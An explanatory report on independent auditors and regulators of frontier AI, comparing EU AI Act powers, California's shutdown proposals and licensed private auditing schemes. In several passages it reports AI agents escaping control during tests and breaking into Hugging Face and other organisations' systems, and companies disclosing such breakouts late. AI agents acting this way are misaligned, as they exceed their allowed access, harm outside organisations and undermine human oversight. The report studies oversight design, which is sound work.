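# Independent AI auditors and regulators with legal power to intervene: how effective they can be

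## What independent oversight means and what powers a law can give

Independent oversight of frontier AI means that people outside a company examine how it builds, tests and releases its most capable models, and in some cases can make it act on what they find. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Laws usually identify these companies by size. California, New York and Illinois all cover developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and place heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

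One reason for outside checks is that the developer's staff run the safety tests and see the failures, while everyone else sees only what the company chooses to publish. Another is that the company makes money by releasing the model, preferably before a competitor does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this a structural conflict of interest in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Companies that compete on capability and speed also decide whether a system is too risky to release, and their safety teams come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early. Public documents rarely give exact test conditions, and readers cannot tell from them whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

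Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. During a security test in July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had admitted to the state's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. No court has ruled on the allegation, and OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has had the same problem. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

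Somebody has to examine AI companies' information on the public's behalf, because publishing all of it would not solve the problem. Some details would help attackers or people trying to build weapons, others are legitimate trade secrets, and many need an expert to interpret them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach that California's 2025 frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, follows. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. How well that works depends on who verifies the claims and what they can do when one is false.

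### Auditors, evaluators and regulators

An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An independent auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard and reports a conclusion. A regulator is a public body with legal power to supervise companies and enforce rules.

Suppose a model may be able to break into computer networks. An evaluator tests it on simulated networks and records how many it gets into. An auditor checks whether the company ran such tests before release, as it promised in its published safety policy, and whether the results support what the company told the public. A regulator decides whether the company broke a rule and, if so, what the consequences should be.

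People often use the word "audit" loosely. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts evaluations, inspections and monitoring all as audits. Brundage and colleagues use stricter definitions. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training, and evaluation measures the properties of a system or an organisation. A frontier AI audit combines the two with deep access to non-public information. The same organisation can do both evaluations and audits. METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, also reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues place that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

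Several bodies can share the work of an audit. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and they compared who does each in nine high-risk fields. In aircraft certification, public bodies are heavily involved at every step. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. California has begun to build a system similar to the radio one for AI, using independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private auditors that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems.

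### Independence from the company and from the executive

An overseer's funding, appointment or staff can make it dependent on the company it checks. Under the company-pays model, the audited company both chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments of AI use only public information and products, but that evaluators who need more depend on the developer for access and sometimes for funding. The new state laws limit this dependence but do not end it. California's law on IVOs lets them accept payment from the company at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Illinois has a similar rule on payment and also bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. A second California law bars an auditor from assigning anyone who, within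 the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the matter under audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Evaluators also depend on the laboratories for access, even when they take no fee. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want to be invited back. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports the remark. It also reports that a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer pick them.

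Independence from the executive, the branch of government that a president, governor or cabinet heads, is a separate matter. The executive may want its country's companies to beat foreign rivals, it buys AI systems for its own use, and it may want to punish a company whose owners it dislikes. It can act on these interests through the powers to appoint or dismiss the overseer's head, set the overseer's budget and give it instructions. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, closes off most of these routes for national privacy authorities. Their members may not take instructions from anyone, each authority has its own staff and a separate budget, and a member loses office early only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. Lawyers call this limit on dismissal removal protection.

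All of this is formal independence, or independence as set out in law. Actual independence shows in a body's decisions, such as whether it ever rules against a large company or embarrasses a minister. An overseer with every formal protection can still drift into serving the companies it oversees, which is known as capture. An official may also act boldly even though a governor could dismiss them at any time.

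Independence from companies and independence from government also conflict. Public funding frees an overseer from the company but gives government control of its budget, while company fees free it from government but make it depend on the company. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because this keeps any single institution from controlling AI oversight, yet they also want public authorities to accredit those auditors and punish negligent ones, which gives government indirect influence. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

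### Standing and the scale of powers

In its narrow legal sense, standing is the right to bring or join a case. A plaintiff in a US federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. An auditor who discovers a dangerous practice has usually suffered no such injury. A statute can also reserve the right to sue for one official. Latham & Watkins note that only the state's attorney general can bring a case under the Illinois act, so neither an auditor who documents a violation nor a member of the public can sue the developer.

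Statutory standing to intervene is wider, covering any right that a law gives a body to act on a company's conduct without the company's consent, from demanding documents to ordering a halt or going to court. Most AI evaluation today requires that consent because it is done under confidential contracts, and a company that dislikes an evaluator's report can decline to renew the contract. A statutory right lasts until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down.

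Such rights may let an overseer, from roughly the weakest power to the strongest, ask questions, compel documents, inspect, publish findings, be heard, require a reply, order a correction, halt an activity, fine or sue.

The lower powers concern information. Anyone can ask a company for it, as the non-profit CDP does with a yearly questionnaire about carbon emissions, which companies may leave unanswered. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can compel documents with a subpoena. If a firm refuses, a court can order it to comply and then punish continued refusal as contempt. Documents show only what a company wrote down, so some overseers also have the power to inspect. US federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, without advance notice. The equivalent for AI would be testing the model itself and questioning the staff who trained it.

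A body may also have rights of voice, which let it put pressure on a company or another authority but leave the decision with them. New York City's health department gives restaurants letter grades, which owners must post where customers can see them. California's Public Advocates Office has a right to argue for customers when the state's utilities commission sets electricity rates, though the commission can rule against it. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and does not make rules, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer each of its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any.

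The remaining powers let an overseer impose consequences whether or not anyone agrees with the overseer. The US Federal Aviation Administration orders corrections through airworthiness directives, which require the owners of an aircraft type to fix a defect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission halted the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States. US states sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s, which led to a 1998 settlement between the companies and 46 states.

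The order is approximate. A halt can cost a company far more than a fine. A lawsuit may end in damages and a court order, but it leaves the decision to a judge and can take years. A body may also have a power high in the order but lack the lower ones that make it useful. California's attorney general can sue, but in his complaint he accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation, so by his account the power to sue did not get the state the facts it sought.

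### Where today's AI bodies stand

The table places seven bodies on this scale as of early December 2026.

| Body | Tie to the developer | Tie to the executive | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Needs the developer's permission for access | None by law | Ask, and publish what its agreements allow |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement | Part of a government department | Ask; no statute obliges a developer to cooperate |
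| California's IVOs | The developer chooses and may pay | A state agency designates them | Ask; no developer has to hire one |
| Illinois's auditors, from 2028 | The developer chooses and pays | The state does not pick them | See the documents an audit needs, by a legal duty on the developer |
| EU AI Office | None; public money and staff | Part of the European Commission, the EU's executive | Order corrections, take a model off the market, fine |
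| EU scientific panel | Members must be independent of developers | The Commission selects them | Be heard, through a formal warning called a qualified alert |
| State attorneys general | None; public money and staff | In most states voters elect them separately from the governor | Sue |

METR and the scientific panel are independent but have little power. No minister can tell METR what to conclude, and the panel's experts cannot work for the companies they warn about. But a developer can refuse METR access, and the AI Office can decide not to act on the panel's alerts. The AI Office has the strongest powers in the table but no legal separation from the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes Europe's own AI industry. The UK institute has no basis in statute and no formal independence from ministers, and its influence depends on its expertise and on developers'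 willingness to give it access.

Nobody in California has the power to order an AI model shut down. A November 2026 state report proposed creating that power for imminent catastrophic threats, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Governor Newsom then asked legislators to pass a bill within 30 days, before he leaves office, as Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

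### What counts as effective

Stein and colleagues call an audit effective if it assesses benefits and harms accurately with little cost and delay, though they did not measure this directly in their nine cases. This standard applies only to the audit itself, and a company can receive an accurate report without changing its conduct. It is harder to determine whether an overseer changes what developers do. That requires evidence that the overseer found problems, that the company changed its conduct, and that it would not have made the change anyway.

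Tests by the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, meet the first two. Brundage and colleagues report that both found safety issues in models before release and that the developers then addressed them. The third is open, because the developers' own testers might soon have caught the same flaws. Strong evidence on this comes from comparisons, for example between similar companies with and without auditors, and an experiment that assigns auditors at random would be better still.

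OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to tell what caused a change without such a comparison. The company published a new framework for disclosing incidents on September 16, two months before California sued, so the lawsuit cannot have caused that change. Press coverage, worried customers or the prospect of investigation might have, but all three put pressure on the company at about the same time. Counting the problems an overseer finds can also mislead, because one who finds very few may be incompetent or may have frightened companies into fixing things before the visit.

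Three views of who should do this work dominate the debate. The first favours a public regulator with its own powers. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that officials should have rights to information and wide discretion, because no other form of regulation can control the risks of frontier AI while keeping its benefits. Brundage and colleagues support the second view, in which private auditors examine developers while public authorities set the standards and discipline the auditors, since most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. The third relies on insurers who price the risk, courts that make developers pay for harm, and checks that companies accept voluntarily.

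## The case for a public regulator that can order and halt

Supporters of a public regulator argue that only public authority can compel access, bind every developer and stop a release. An evaluator who works by invitation sees only what the developer agrees to show. An auditor can advise against releasing a model, but the company may release it anyway. Companies can also decline outside checks, so a voluntary scheme may miss the developer that most needs checking.

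Access matters because some of the danger arises before the public sees a model. The Hugging Face attack came out of an internal security test, which people with access only to released products could not have observed. Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that officials with rights to information could learn of new capabilities before anyone else outside the company, and could see how the company uses AI tools in its own work.

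A law also reaches companies that would not volunteer. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they comply with its AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Act still applies to Meta. Common rules can also ease competitive pressure, because a company that holds back a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that does not. In September 2026, several industry leaders endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown in development (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). A binding rule would assure each company that its rivals had to slow down too.

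The power to stop a release matters most when the release cannot be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a later fine cannot retrieve the copies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for regulating frontier AI developers, argues that frontier models are hard to control because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and because it is difficult to prevent people from misusing a released model or to stop its capabilities from spreading. The paper therefore proposes that governments set safety standards and require developers to register and report before harm occurs.

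### Supervision on the model of banking

Wills develops the argument furthest in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, which he wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and summarised in his shorter essay. He defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors, for example, read internal risk assessments, interview employees at all levels and examine new products before they reach the market. They can require changes when they see a worrying pattern, even if no rule covers it.

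Suppose a developer's internal tests show that a new model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Under a fixed rule, officials could act only if its drafters had foreseen that ability and set a limit on it. A supervisor could read the results, question the staff who ran the tests and compare the company's precautions with those of its rivals. The supervisor might then suggest tighter controls on who can use the model, and delay the release if the company refused.

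The legal basis would be a law prohibiting developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Wills expects supervisors to begin gently, by collecting regular reports from developers and giving advice that spreads good safety practices between companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. A company that cooperates could expect lighter treatment, which gives it a reason to volunteer information.

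Wills recommends supervision only where three conditions hold: no other approach to regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three. Rigid rules would soon be out of date, and lawsuits after the event deal poorly with society-wide harms, such as those from someone using a model to develop weapons. The most serious risks are still speculative, and supervision lets a government watch for them without imposing heavy rules in advance.

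Wills's argument depends mostly on the first condition. If licensed private auditors or insurers could control the same risks, his own test would rule out government supervision. His case for the third condition draws on aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection, where governments supervise companies that know more than they do. He concludes that supervisors often work effectively despite limited accountability. However, these industries have longer accident records and more settled engineering standards than AI, and no government has yet supervised an AI developer in the way he describes.

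Wills also lists ways supervision can go wrong. Officials may use their discretion arbitrarily or block useful inventions, and companies may not know in advance what will satisfy them. Supervisors may become too deferential to an industry that can offer them much higher salaries. Their remit may expand until it distracts them from the gravest risks, and the secrets they hold would attract hackers. He believes governments can manage these problems if they hire capable people, limit supervision to the most advanced developers and protect the information well. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on his work, treats capture by industry as supervisors' most common problem. It draws its lessons mainly from finance, which it argues is more instructive than nuclear power even though a nuclear accident looks more like an AI catastrophe.

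### How the EU's powers work, step by step

The European Union has given a public body much of what Wills asks for. Duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and AI that acts outside human control. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, and four articles of the AI Act set out its main powers.

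Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for its documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Sources differ on whether a company can be fined for ignoring a single request. It can according to the Mondaq summary, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes an extra stage, in which the Commission sends a new request and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

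If the company's answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access it can demand, including the model's source code and weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state during a test. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, so that the company cannot learn what they are looking for.

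The regulation also includes rules meant to keep the outside experts independent. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and look at any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission chooses the expert, though the provider can object.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can request from a provider: complying with its duties, reducing a risk, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause harm across the EU. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make promises from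 that dialogue binding.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

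A full case could take many months, so the implementing regulation adds an emergency route. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must first make a prima facie finding, based on an initial look at the evidence, that the provider has infringed the Act, so this power would not cover a dangerous model that breaks no rule.

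The EU system also differs from Wills's proposal in that a provider does not need a licence from the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. The Office has to discover a problem and build a case for stopping the release, whereas a licensing authority could withhold the licence until the developer satisfied it.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's summary gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. A Commission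 spokesman confirmed them the same day to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen wrote about the requests on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, quoted in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not receive the requests because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. By 11 October the Commission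 was reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

In July, shortly after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is some evidence that the Act gets information to officials early. The duties were already in force, but the Commission could not yet fine model providers, so the prospect of enforcement may also have helped.

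In October the Commission publicly tied its requests to the two companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both over the hacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, said the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how customers use models. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the October reports may describe those letters rather than a new round.

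By late November, the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Coverage up to early December describes requests for information, but no evaluation under Article 92, corrective order or fine.

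OpenAI and Anthropic could also challenge the Commission's authority. Some lawyers say the AI Act covers only models on the market, and these agents escaped from tests. A Commission official replied that the rules will not be applied during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports this reply and says such a broad reading could lead to the first court battles under the Act. If a court rejected that reading, the AI Office would lose its authority over models that escape during testing, which is how both companies' incidents began. Wills's prohibition would avoid this problem because it would cover training as well as sale.

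Some supporters of the Act want the Commission to go further. Three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that they asked for information requests to be followed by the full range of measures, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Article 92 already allows the Commission to do much of this checking, so their complaint is about how it uses its powers.

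### California's plan for a shutdown power

California's plan goes further than the EU's, but most of it is still a proposal. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for their models. A year later he signed the milder Senate Bill 53, which requires them to publish their own safety frameworks and report critical incidents. After the hacks of 2026 he ordered state agencies to reconsider audits and kill switches, and on 18 November he released their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

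Four outside experts advised the state's Government Operations Agency on the report. They included Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI. The table compares current law with the recommendations as described in the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), and by CalMatters.

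| Subject | Law in early December 2026 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards for all developers |
| Outside verification | Voluntary | Mandatory during training, development and deployment |
| Status of auditors | A state agency designates them | The state licenses them and can revoke a licence for lack of independence or expertise |
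| Choice of auditor | The developer chooses | The state considers assigning auditors itself |
| Critical incidents | Developers report within 15 days | Developers report within 48 hours |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power to order one | State officials can order one immediately |
| AI that designs AI | No power to cap it | The state can cap it, and developers disclose the computing power they use for it |

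The last row concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state could limit the development and use of such systems. Few existing proposals would give a government this much control over a company's research, and the summaries do not explain how officials would tell a prohibited use from ordinary programming with AI tools.

Officials could use the shutdown power if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, according to UA.News. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. California's emergency services office would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance.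 According to CalMatters, the power is for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system itself. Developers would have to show beforehand that they can shut their models down.

The plan combines a public regulator with private auditors. The state would decide on standards, licences and shutdowns. Licensed auditors would turn the standards into tests, examine the models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. State officials would therefore depend on private firms for much of what they know, whereas the EU's AI Office can carry out its own evaluations.

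The recommendations have no legal force, and legislators had not enacted any of them by early December. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, when they can introduce new bills. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", CalMatters reports. Anthropic welcomed the attention to independent evaluation but did not endorse the whole plan. Newsom has told agencies to speed up their implementation of two existing laws, SB 813 on verification organisations and AB 1405 on a register of auditors.

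The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) examined another Californian proposal, a ballot initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission. The commission would be a new independent state body with authority over frontier AI companies. Its independence addresses a worry about the November report, that a governor's own officials might decide when to shut down a company the governor likes or dislikes.

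### Proposals in Washington and London

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would add a shutdown provision to federal law. Soares describes the American proposals as requiring developers to build in a way to suspend or shut down a model that poses severe risks. Such a switch helps a regulator only if the law also specifies who may order the company to use it. Under the Californian report's proposals, developers would have to prove that the switch works, and the state could order them to use it.

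The federal outlook is uncertain. CalMatters reports that President Trump favours faster AI development to compete with China and has dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". In November, however, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Uuk notes from voter surveys that concerns about AI and data centres were part of the reason. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on catastrophic AI risks as a state senator, won a House seat and has promised to introduce safety legislation there, though the president could veto it.

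The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Britain has so far left AI to its existing regulators, such as those for data protection, communications and financial services, each within its own field. A statute could add legal authority to the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which tests models only by agreement. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a paper from Oxford, argues that a clear law would also help developers by making their obligations predictable. It focuses mainly on the problem that a British law would have to cover foreign companies. It suggests that other countries might copy British rules, or that companies might follow them elsewhere too. This "London Effect" would extend the law's influence without Britain having to enforce it abroad.

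### The objection that regulators are too slow

Critics say that public regulators cannot keep up with AI. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. After its governor vetoed outside audits and a kill switch, California took two years to return to them.

Wills argues that supervision suits a fast-moving technology because officials can adjust their approach as they learn. Once a legislature has given them discretion and the right to information, they can respond to a new capability without waiting for new regulations. They can start with advice and escalate if the evidence worsens. Arab 48 reports that Virkkunen defends the AI Act on similar grounds, saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that a scientific panel of 60 experts helps the Commission keep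 up with the technology.

The European record only partly supports this reply. The AI Office sent its first questions within three weeks of gaining its powers, but about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Three months later it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for basic facts such as the number of incidents. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for early use of the powers, told Soares that the Office's actions in its first six months will probably shape enforcement long afterwards. She recommends concentrating its small staff on the few providers with the most capable models.

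Supporters can also write the law so that an order takes effect before disputes over it are settled. California's proposed shutdown would take effect while the courts considered it, and the EU's interim measures can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. This speed makes mistakes more harmful, because a wrongly halted company loses business until a judge or the regulator lifts the order. Acting quickly also does not help if officials learn of a danger late, as they may when an emergency order depends on reports from the developer or its auditor.

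## The case for licensed private auditors

Supporters of licensed private auditors want governments to decide how safe frontier AI has to be, and private specialists to check whether developers meet that standard. They agree with supporters of a public regulator that only a government can make every company submit to checks, but disagree with them about who should do the technical work.

Supporters of licensed private auditors mainly argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules written in advance go out of date as the models improve. They say private auditors work closer to the technology and that competition pushes them to keep their methods current. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the argument this way, although the institute opposes current proposals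 because developers would choose and pay their own auditors. A private firm can also offer the salaries that AI specialists expect and use the same people to examine several developers. Even the EU's AI Office, which has the power to test models itself, is allowed to appoint outside experts to do it.

Private auditing could also grow faster than a government agency. A firm can hire without waiting for a legislature to approve a budget, and new firms can enter the market as demand rises. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information, under carefully controlled terms, with financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. But they also list expanding the supply of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent problems. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill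 that would make audits compulsory, allows for a shortage of auditors. Its most demanding audits would become compulsory only a year after the government first licenses an organisation with the capacity to do them. The head of Congress's audit office would report every year on how many such organisations exist and how much work they can handle.

Licensing gives the government power over auditors. Officials who cannot judge a model may still be able to judge whether an auditor has qualified staff and is independent of the industry. Under the bill, they would have to revoke an auditor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. The auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give auditors a strong reason to document the flaws they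 find. The government would still need its own experts, because officials would have to find every element of an applicant's testing plan adequate before granting a licence.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts who advised California on its November report, calls her version of the idea "regulatory markets". It works as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. It might decide, for example, that a model must not give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon.
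2. Private organisations apply to oversee developers, and the government licenses those it expects to achieve the outcomes.
3. Each developer must buy oversight from a licensed organisation. One might rely on automated tests and another on biologists who try to extract dangerous advice from the model, and the developer can choose between them.
4. The government holds the overseers to account for the outcomes and can withdraw the licence of one that fails.

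The law sets the goal and leaves the method to the overseers, who can change a test without asking a legislature. Because overseers compete for developers' business, one that finds a cheaper or more accurate test should win customers, but so might one that asks fewer hard questions. Licensing is supposed to prevent overseers from competing by being lax, but it can do so only if the government can distinguish a cheap, good test from a lax one. Telling them apart is easier when failures are common. If catastrophes are rare, a careless overseer may go years without one, and its record will look as good as a careful rival's.

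Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls his version "private governance". He compares it to bank supervision, which Wills uses to argue for supervision by officials. A non-profit called Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation and backed Senate Bill 813 in California, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Early versions of SB 813 replaced Hadfield's obligation with an incentive. California's attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. Each body would have needed a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, weapons, malign persuasion and models that act autonomously. The developer of a certified model would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows that legislators first weakened this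 defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut, and later removed it. The original defence would have given developers a strong reason to accept outside checks, but it would also have made it harder for injured people to win damages, even if the private body had certified the model carelessly.

### The frontier AI auditing proposal

In January 2026 Brundage and 47 co-authors set out what a rigorous private audit would involve. Ball is one of them, as is Bri Treece of Fathom. Others work for METR, for Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, and for the product-testing company UL Solutions. They know the work well, but their employers could also gain from the plan. The authors each contributed to parts of the paper and do not necessarily endorse all of it. It recommends eight principles:

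1. Audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.
2. Auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of AI and the way it makes safety decisions.
3. Each audit states how much confidence readers can place in it, on a scale of four assurance levels.
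4. Auditors see confidential material, such as training processes and the inside of a model, and interview staff, under rules that protect the company's secrets.
5. Monitoring continues between major audits, and a finding lapses when the assumptions behind it no longer hold.
6. Auditors are independent experts who disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and the industry.
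7. Auditors follow a standard process but choose their own measures of safety. The company can correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.
8. Reports have a common structure, with full versions for the company's board and sometimes for regulators, and redacted or summarised versions for the public.

Monitoring between audits matters because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. With only a yearly audit, people outside the company would go long periods without knowing whether the last report was still accurate.

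The paper also warns that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise. To prevent this, it proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body would be a non-profit that could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. It could update its standards at the pace of the private sector, subject to final government approval. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of how good the audits are.

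The paper's recommended next steps use incentives to get developers to accept audits. Governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence, and could settle how far insurance policies must cover AI risks. These steps would not create a general legal duty to undergo an audit, so a developer that sold nothing to the government could still refuse.

### What the laws require

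New York's RAISE Act imposes much the same disclosure duties as California's SB 53. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley.

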